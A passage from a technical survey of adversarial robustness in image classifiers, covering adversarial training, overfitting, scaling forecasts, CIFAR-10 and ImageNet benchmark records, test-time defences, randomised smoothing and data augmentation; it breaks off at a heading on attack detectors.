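The proof uses a simplified world with two classes. Each input has one strong signal, which points to the right class with probability *p*, and *d* weak signals. Each weak signal averages 2/√*d* in the direction of the right class, with noise of standard deviation 1. Together, the weak signals identify the class about 97.7% of the time. But if *d* is 3,072, each averages 0.036, and an attacker who can change each one by 0.072 can reverse all the averages so that they point to the wrong class. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the strong signal,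 which is right less often. A rotation moves the weak signals to new positions and leaves the strong one in place.

In this world, a classifier that labels at least 1 − η of randomly rotated inputs correctly has an accuracy under attack of at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

With *p* = 0.7 and 95% accuracy on rotated inputs, the limit is 59%. With *p* = 0.99, the limit is 99%, so the conflict nearly disappears when the strong signal is reliable. The theorem therefore applies to real photographs only if they have no reliable cues that survive an attack, and it cannot establish that they have none.

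The proof adapts an earlier one about the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Kamath and colleagues point out that high accuracy on unrotated inputs does not guarantee high accuracy on rotated ones, since the best classifier for unrotated inputs is at most 85% accurate on rotated ones. They accept that their result can be read as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on a broader test set. That reading seems right, because nothing in the argument is specific to rotation.

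Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used random rotations of up to 180 degrees either way and pixel attacks at 8/255:

| Training | Under pixel attack | Unaltered | Randomly rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 92.9% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Both at once | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
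| Rotations, then both in stages | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 points under attack and by 25 points on unaltered images. Training for one goal and then the other did not help, because the network lost what it had learned first. The method in the last row starts with smaller rotations and a budget of 2/255 and increases both as training slows down. It did better than training on everything at once in all three columns, so part of the apparent trade-off came from how the networks were trained.

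Adversarial training alone hardly changed accuracy on rotated images, which went from 34.0% to 33.1%. The claim that it harms spatial robustness is based instead on how often a network keeps its original prediction when the image is rotated, which fell as the training budget grew. Conversely, the average distance from an image to the decision boundary shrank as the range of training rotations widened.

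### Which changes should count as safe?

Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a change preserves an image's true label. A slight tilt changes many pixels by a large amount without changing what the photo shows, while a smaller change in pixel values could turn one object into another.

One remedy, used by Engstrom et al. and Liu et al., is to limit physical quantities such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a light. These limits are easy to understand, but they cover only the changes the designer lists, and they depend on the task. For example, a photo of a cat can be turned upside down and still show a cat, but the same rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

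Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure the danger of a change by its direction. For each image, they take training images from other classes and treat the straight line towards each one as an unsafe direction. Their measure, projected displacement, is

threat = largest value of (distance moved towards the other image) ÷ (half the distance to that image).

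A threat of 1 means the change moves the input halfway towards an image of another class. If that image is 100 units away and the change moves the input 20 units towards it, the threat is 20/50 = 0.4. Random noise scores low even when it is strong, because little of it points towards any particular image.

They tested the measure on ImageNet with 150 corruptions (30 types at five strengths). For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two photographs from different classes. No l-infinity limit could exclude the unsafe changes without excluding many harmless ones. Projected displacement separated most of the unsafe changes from the harmless ones, about as well as DreamSim, a network trained on people's judgements of similarity. It needs no such training, and it avoids a weakness of network-based measures, which are themselves open to attack. It rated severe weather and digital corruptions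 as unsafe, which is arguably correct, since they remove much of the picture.

Replacing one photograph with another is easy to recognise as unsafe, but the definition can miss subtler unsafe changes. Any change smaller than half the distance to the nearest image of another class has a threat below 1, whatever it depicts. Repainting a speed limit from 30 to 80 changes the correct answer but alters only a small part of a street photo, so it could count as safe. Muthukumar and colleagues let designers give more weight to important regions of an image, which would help if someone has marked where the sign is.

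## What does training on adversarial examples achieve?

Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool with the kind of change used in training, up to the maximum size used. On CIFAR-10, attacks that make changes of up to 8/255 reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, while the best adversarially trained network still labels 75% of test images correctly. The protection extends to attack programs not used in training, but it is weaker against larger changes and changes measured by another distance. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images and does not show whether an attack has taken place.

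### A training set that keeps changing

Adversarial training is data augmentation with copies that depend on the network itself. A developer can rotate or blur every training image before training starts. The most harmful perturbation depends on the current weights, so training has to find it again as the weights change. The goal is to minimise, on average, the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause, which makes this a min-max problem. Nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use a typical version for CIFAR-10:

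1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each, within the budget of 8/255.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each pixel value, and move the value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, then discard those images and take the next batch.

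Suppose a pixel value of 120 starts at 123 after the random change. If raising it keeps increasing the loss, the attack moves it to 125, then 127, and stops at the limit of 128. If raising it further would reduce the loss, the attack lowers it instead. When the same photograph comes up again in training, the attack starts over against the updated weights.

Many teams use a loss called TRADES in step 5. It combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. A larger penalty weight, β, usually favours robustness over clean accuracy.

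Training this way takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training. An ordinary update takes roughly as much as running the network three times, once forwards and the equivalent of twice more to calculate the gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 runs for an adversarial update, 21 for the attack and six for the final loss and its gradients.

### False confidence from old or weak attacks

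A developer might reduce this computation by making one adversarial example for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reusing them throughout training. The network then only has to classify those 50,000 fixed examples correctly, which does little to prepare it for the new ones an attacker computes against its finished weights. Testing on stored attacks would hide this problem, because attacks computed on one network can be much weaker against another, as they were in experiments by Laugros and colleagues.

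Another way to reduce computation is to recompute the attack each time but take only one gradient step. Training this way can fail abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The one-step attack changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, and the network can learn to label that altered copy correctly while still mislabelling copies that an attack with more steps would find.

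Choosing a network by its accuracy on clean images alone can mean choosing one with no protection against attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 12/255 labelled 80.2% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack. Networks trained with two other single-step methods avoided this collapse and were 30.2% and 32.1% accurate under attack, but their accuracy on clean images was lower, at 62.6% and 71.1%.

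*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong single-step method that still collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a small ResNet-18. A method with several attack steps was more accurate but took several times as much computation.

Most of the training can still use weak attacks if stronger ones follow. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ImageNet networks with one-step attacks on half-size images, then briefly with three-step attacks on full-size images. Using three steps from the start doubled the computation in the first stage but left robust accuracy unchanged at 52.5%. Using one step in both stages reduced it to 50.6%.

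### How far can scale take it?

To find out why CIFAR-10 remains unsolved, Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. The networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights, and the training sets contained between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. In its simplest form, for generated images as good as real ones, it is

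L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results (this β has nothing to do with TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third, *E*, remains however large they get, and it is bigger when the generated images are worse.

According to the formula, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computing power used to train it. A network of 79 million weights, trained with the same computing power on more images, raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger network trained on 300 million generated images then reached 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

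Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that, in the long term, robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for their record network. They equate the larger figure to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then used for large AI models.

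The estimate extends the fitted curve by almost a factor of a billion, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes the same type of network and training method. The team concludes that progress needs better algorithms and architectures, because scaling up the existing ones would be impractical.

### When the label no longer fits

A score of 100% may also be impossible because a change of at most 8/255 sometimes alters what a 32 × 32 pixel image shows, yet the benchmark still counts the original label as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those images and then the clean ones.

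Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau.

The team classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human average 96.46%.

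These figures are rough. Only three researchers took part, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so part of the shortfall comes from the photographs being tiny and blurry. The attack was aimed at the network, so 90.46% is weak evidence of how people would do against an attack aimed at them. The close match with the plateau may be partly luck. Even so, the invalid images show that some of the remaining "errors" on this benchmark are reasonable answers. They also suggest that the problem will grow as networks improve, since earlier studies found that perturbations computed against robust networks fool people more easily.

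### The current records

The table shows the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 from selected years. Figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench, where an ordinary network scores 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
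| 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The last row is from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, for far longer than usual. They describe their 74.97% as an improvement of 3.9 points, but that is over the 71.07% from 2023. The gain over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.3 points.

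In April 2026 RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first and did not list Wu and colleagues' model. The network that led Bunzel's comparison with 75.28% was in second place. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the Bartoldson network. MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal signals, but it also obstructs gradients, so AutoAttack overestimates its benefit. An attack that calculates gradients using a smooth approximation of MeanSparse lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

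On ImageNet, the highest published robust accuracy appears to be 71.0%, which Wang and colleagues reached in 2024 at an attack budget of 4/255, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images. The best earlier result in their comparison was 59.6%. Their network has a billion weights and trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. With the amount of training held fixed, moving from ImageNet's 1.3 million images to a more varied set of 13 million raised robust accuracy from 54.7% to 56.1%. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 forecast, because their attack budget is half the one used for CIFAR-10 and gives an attacker less chance of turning a detailed photograph into something else.

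### Does the protection hold against new attacks?

Good adversarial training appears to teach a network to resist more than the ten-step attack used in training. AutoAttack includes methods that the training never used, one of which needs no gradients, yet accuracy under AutoAttack is usually only about one percentage point lower than under a long run of projected gradient descent.

Newer attacks have not lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks much. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench, from 2023, has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. MALT, an attack published in 2024, lowered that to 42.66%.

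Training with weaker attacks gives less reliable protection. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the model trained with the better of the two single-step training methods was 51.3% accurate under 50 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, but 42.4% accurate under AutoAttack.

Large gains measured with a single attack therefore need checking. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) added extra labels to adversarial training and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 29.7% to 67.3%. That is close to the record set by Wang and colleagues' billion-weight network, even though the attack had almost twice the perturbation budget and the ResNet-50 made only ten passes over the training set. But they tested the network only with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. If the extra labels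 make gradients less useful to the attacker, a test with AutoAttack could give a much lower figure.

### Larger budgets and other distances

The protection fades beyond the training budget. A defender can train for a bigger budget, but that lowers accuracy both with and without an attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, networks trained and tested at the same budget had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

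| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 71.1% | 32.1% |

Training for one distance gives partial protection against attacks that use another. Wang and colleagues tested ImageNet networks trained only for l-infinity attacks against l2 and l1 attacks. The l1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. They set budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75 respectively:

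| Network | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L, 104 million weights | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| Swin-B, 88 million weights | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ViT-g, 1 billion weights | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The largest network lost almost nothing against l2 attacks but 24 points against l1 attacks, because of how an attacker can distribute each budget. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Spread evenly across them, the l2 budget of 2 changes each value by little more than one brightness step, well within the four steps that the network trained on. The l1 budget of 75 would change each value by about an eighth of a step if spread evenly, but an attacker can instead use it to turn 75 values from completely dark to completely bright, which is a far larger change to each value than any in training.

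The range of possible attacks is wider still. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark of nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended models. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could use any of these attacks. Defences can also fail against rotations and shifts, as the tests by Engstrom and colleagues showed.

### The cost in clean accuracy

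Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary one overstates the cost of adversarial training, because the two usually have different designs. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The last column includes only exact matches:

| Benchmark | Average clean accuracy | Gap, similar design | Gap, same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 budget 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
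| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

Of the 184 models with an ordinary counterpart, only two beat it, each by about 0.4 points. The averages include old models, and newer models lose less.

Some of the drop in clean accuracy comes from poor settings. When Wu and colleagues lowered β in the TRADES loss from 6 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 93.1% to 95.2% and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.2%. An earlier team had found β = 5 best for a different type of network, so developers who copy a setting from one design to another may lose clean accuracy needlessly.

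Adversarial training also reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. Amerehi and Healy found that standard adversarial training at a large budget raised a ResNet-50's average error on clean ImageNet images from 20.9% to 32.2%, and the standard deviation of error rates across classes from 15.7 to 17.8 points. A network with acceptable average accuracy may therefore have become poor at the class that matters most, and a developer can discover this only by testing each class. The ResNet-50 also made more errors on natural corruptions, as networks often do when trained with large budgets.

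### Unfamiliar images, and no alarm

Adversarial training covers small changes to the training images and gives no guarantee about inputs far from them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. For example, one network chose "lion" and the other chose "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

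The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with individual participants 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted those choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because the two networks in a pair always chose opposite labels and a participant could agree with only one of them. That average is therefore not evidence that the networks were guessing. The narrow range does show that none of the four was clearly better than the rest at predicting participants' choices.

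Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also cite earlier work on small images in which people tended to side with a robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's judgements closer to people's, but a considerable gap remains.

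An adversarially trained classifier also gives no warning when an attack succeeds. Under AutoAttack, Bartoldson and colleagues' network gives 7,371 correct answers and 2,629 wrong ones, all in the same form, so an operator who wants a warning needs a separate detector.

### Cleaning the input or adapting the network

Some defences do extra computation on each image they receive. Input cleaning alters the image before classification to remove a possible perturbation, often using a second network. Test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier's weights or internal signals to suit the image. Both could in theory respond to attacks not covered in training.

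Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of these methods with attacks designed for each one. None was significantly better than a good network that stays fixed after training. Four of them made an already robust network weaker. These are five of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | Running time | Reported accuracy | Retested accuracy | Network without the defence |
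|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Cleaning with a hand-designed objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cleaning with the help of extra images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Cleaning with a self-supervised task | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The generative model protected an otherwise undefended network, but far less than adversarial training does, and it required 176 times as much computation to run.

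The original tests were flawed. Many steps of cleaning can make gradients vanish or explode, and random steps make them noisy, so a standard attack struggles to find adversarial examples even when they exist. The original test of the first defence in the table used images made by running AutoAttack on the underlying network. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of those images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues replaced them with properly attacked images, accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

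*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that, under AutoAttack, its cleaning method roughly matches the best defences trained without extra data. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack was not designed for defences of this kind, so this result alone doesn't show how well the method would resist an attacker who knows about the cleaning. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) adds a final layer that adjusts to each batch of images and reports gains for several adversarially trained networks. Wang warns that ordinary attacks would overstate the benefit, and so tests the layer with attacks computed on several substitutes, including the original network without the layer.

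## When does ordinary augmentation help against attacks?

Ordinary augmentation can help considerably against attacks when another part of the defence deals with the worst case. Training on random noise makes it possible to build a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, and cropped, patched and generated images make adversarial training much more effective. Augmentation on its own gives little protection against pixel attacks of the usual size. The evidence for a 2025 theory that it gives more protection comes partly from tests with weak attacks.

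### A vote among noisy copies

In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise gave only moderate protection against attacks. Randomised smoothing gets more from the same training by changing how the network classifies an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use this procedure:

1. Train a network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
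2. To classify a new image, make many copies, add fresh noise of the same strength to each, and run the network on all of them.
3. Output the label that the network chose most often, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.

The attacker's change is tiny compared with the noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical l2 length of about 28, while the attacker's usual l2 budget is 0.5. Such a small change can shift the vote only by a small, calculable amount.

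Suppose the network labels a share *p* of the noisy copies "cat". The attacker moves the image by an l2 distance *r*, and all its noisy copies move with it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the attack costs "cat" the most votes when the decision boundary is flat and directly faces the attacker's move. A flat boundary that leaves a share *p* of the copies on the "cat" side is σ Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the image, where Φ is again the normal distribution function. The attack brings it closer by *r*, so the share of "cat" votes falls at worst to

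Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means that *r* must be smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, a 90% majority gives a guaranteed radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and a 99% majority gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. An attacker who moved an image with a 99% majority by 0.5 could reduce that majority to about 91%, which would not change the answer. The derivation groups all wrong labels into one class, so it also holds for more than two classes.

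Ford and colleagues used the same expression to predict the distance to a network's nearest error. Their prediction depended on the boundary being roughly flat, but the guarantee for the vote holds for a boundary of any shape. The network itself may still mislabel an image much closer than *R*, but one such error changes too few votes to matter.

### What noise training adds

The guarantee comes from the vote and holds however the developers trained the network. But the majority is useful only if it is correct. Training on noisy images makes the vote accurate, because the network has to classify noisy copies that are unlike anything in a clean training set.

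*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows how much noise training matters for smoothing. It reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under any change up to a stated size. On CIFAR-10, for changes up to an l1 distance of 0.5, three earlier versions of smoothing scored between 10.2% and 12.8% without noise training, about as well as guessing, and between 55.7% and 69.8% with it.

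Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | Guaranteed l2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Later in 2019, adding adversarial training to the method raised the first two certified figures to 56% and 45%.

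Better attacks cannot lower these figures, although they can lower estimates of robust accuracy. But the radii are small for photographs of this size. An attacker who uses the whole l-infinity budget of 4/255 moves a 224 × 224 colour image by an l2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. The guarantee also does not cover rotations or changes in lighting, which can move an image much further.

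The other drawback is computation. Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph and left up to a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it declined for 1%. An attacker who wants the system to decline can make the vote close.

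Recent work tries to avoid so much sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* estimates the vote by treating the network as approximately linear near each image, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at almost ten times the speed. *LipNeXt* (2026) doesn't use a vote. It builds networks with up to billions of weights whose outputs provably cannot change quickly as the image changes, and argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee is unacceptable where security is critical. For most users, the larger problem is probably that many images get no useful guarantee. In the original ImageNet results, about half got none at a radius of 0.5.

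### Why adversarial training runs short of images

Adversarial training already searches for harmful perturbations, so the role of augmentation there is to supply more varied images to attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed why this variety is needed. An ordinary network can usually train for a long time without getting worse on new images. But when they trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%, while its performance on attacked training images kept improving. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

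Robust overfitting occurs when a network learns to withstand attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to new images. It differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network fails against stronger attacks even on its training images.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the weights that did best on them under attack. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published result for TRADES, so part of the apparent progress from newer methods came from stopping at a good time.

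Additional augmentation hardly helped. A smaller network with early stopping reached 53.1% accuracy under attack. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, peaked at 53.3% and ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, peaked at 53.7% and ended at 50.9%. Adding 500,000 real photographs, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier, raised the peak to 59.8%. The network evidently benefited more from new images than from altered copies of the old ones.

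### Averaging the weights

A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, made some of the same augmentations work by combining them with weight averaging. The developer keeps a second set of weights and updates it after every training step:

averaged weights ← 0.999 × averaged weights + 0.001 × current weights.

The network with the averaged weights then classifies the test images. It behaves roughly like a vote among many recent versions of the network, which helps most when those versions are equally good but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting harms the average because successive versions get worse.

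CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, prevents that decline. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three versions from a single CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but each made an average of 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that the other two did not make. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network with 36 million weights:

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
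|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 52.5% | 57.5% |

Even random crops, which do almost nothing against attacks in ordinary training, added 11 points here. Without averaging, CutMix was slightly worse than cropping, but with averaging it was three points better. In a network with 267 million weights, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.2% to 60.1%.

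Mixup gained only 0.9 points over cropping. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending two images destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while pasting in a patch preserves it. CutMix's effect also depended on the type of network. It raised robust accuracy by about two points in a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, but lowered their clean accuracy by about 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. It improved both measures in the Wide ResNets, which have more channels in each layer.

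### Generated images

CutMix can only rearrange existing photographs, and Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that augmented copies are too similar to the training set to add much. They tested this by using a separate network to find the closest match for each altered or generated image. For Mixup, the match was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. For images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, the match was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often.

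With a million images generated by the diffusion model, the robust accuracy of the 267-million-weight network rose from 57.1% to 63.6%. With 100 million images and longer training, it reached 66.1%. The diffusion model had learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the gain required no new photographs. Adversarial training computes a new attack on each generated image, as it does for each real one.

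Gowal and colleagues found that even extremely blurry images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when they made up a fifth of each batch. They drew these images from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. They explain that a large enough network can learn from unrealistic images if the images cover the range of real ones and have sensible labels. Some labels can be wrong, since generated images raised the smaller network's robust accuracy from 54.4% to 58.2% even when the classifier that labelled them was right only 74.5% of the time.

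The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.3%. ImageNet already has over a million real training images, so it may be less short of data.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 70.7%. Their experiments also show how generated images affect robust overfitting. All the networks in this table have 36 million weights and trained for the same length of time:

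| Generated images | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting had practically disappeared by 500,000 images. Beyond a million, more images helped little unless the network was larger or trained for longer. Image quality also mattered. Training on a million images from the same generator gave 57.8% robust accuracy when the generator used five steps and 63.4% when it used 20.

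With a million generated images available, Wang and colleagues tried adding Cutout, CutMix and three more elaborate kinds of augmentation. None beat ordinary crops and flips. This suggests CutMix had helped mainly by making up for a shortage of images, so a developer who can generate good ones may not need it.

### Can augmentation do it alone?

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) presents a theory in which augmentation improves robustness to both corruptions and attacks without adversarial training. Training ends at a minimum, a set of weights with low loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot.

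Yoo and Yoon argue that a small change to an image affects a network's output in the same way as some small change to its weights. If the loss is low on all images close to the training images, it should also be low for all nearby weights, which makes the minimum flat. They connect flat minima to better performance on unfamiliar data. The argument requires an augmentation that can produce every image within some small distance of the original.

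The difficulty is that the proof assumes the trained network has zero loss on everything the augmentation can produce. If that includes every nearby image, the network already resists small attacks by assumption. Real training uses only a finite sample of nearby images, and a network can do well on that sample while an attacker's perturbation still works.

Real augmentations may not meet the requirement either. Yoo and Yoon check how far augmented images are from the originals, but not in which directions they differ. AugMix, for example, blends a few standard edits of varying strength. Many of the resulting images are close to the original, but they cover only a small fraction of the ways an image's 3,072 values can change.

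Their measurements support the theory for corruptions far better than for attacks. These are CIFAR-10 error rates for standard training and for the three augmentations that produced some images close to the originals. RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits:

| Training | Corruptions | l2 attack | l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
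| RandAugment | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |

Under the l-infinity attack, all three augmented networks did slightly worse than the standard one, and all four misclassified nearly every input. The attack was only seven steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255, so a stronger one would reduce their accuracy further.

The gains under the l2 attack are larger but less reliable. The attack had a budget of 0.5 but took 20 steps of 0.0125, which add up to at most 0.25, so it could use only half its budget unless it started from a random point. PixMix also raised clean accuracy from 90.3% to 95.8%, which could account for up to 5.5 points of its 12.4-point gain under attack. PixMix's accuracy under this attack was 34.8%, while the best adversarially trained network from Wang and colleagues' 2023 work reached 84.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

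Flatness did not reliably predict resistance to attacks. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PixMix produced a flatter minimum than standard training by all three of Yoo and Yoon's measures, but error under l2 attack rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. On full ImageNet, none of the augmentations reduced error under l2 attack by more than 0.8 points, and the l-infinity attack had only two steps. Yoo and Yoon acknowledge that they did not test more sophisticated attacks.

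Adding AugMix to adversarial training lowered corruption error from 24.1% to 15.4% but raised error under the l-infinity attack from 94.6% to 98.4%. The adversarially trained network was already failing without AugMix, probably because training with a one-step attack had caused catastrophic overfitting. The result is therefore weak evidence of how AugMix would work with sound adversarial training.

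### What deals with the worst case?

Augmentation helps when another part of the defence handles the perturbations that random sampling misses. In randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies, a proof bounds how much any small perturbation can change the vote. In adversarial training, an attack searches for the worst perturbation of each training image. Random rotations are a partial exception, because sampling alone covers most angles.

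The same augmentation can help in one setting and hurt in another. Cutout made networks easier to attack when Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues added it to ordinary training, but harder to attack when Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with adversarial training and weight averaging.

Noise-trained models show a similar contrast. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 was 28.1% accurate under attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.001. On a 224 × 224-pixel photograph, that budget allows an l2 distance of at most 0.39. Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50, with the vote added, has a certified accuracy of 49% against every perturbation up to an l2 distance of 0.5, which includes all of those attacks.

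## How do detectors recognise attacked inputs, and how well?

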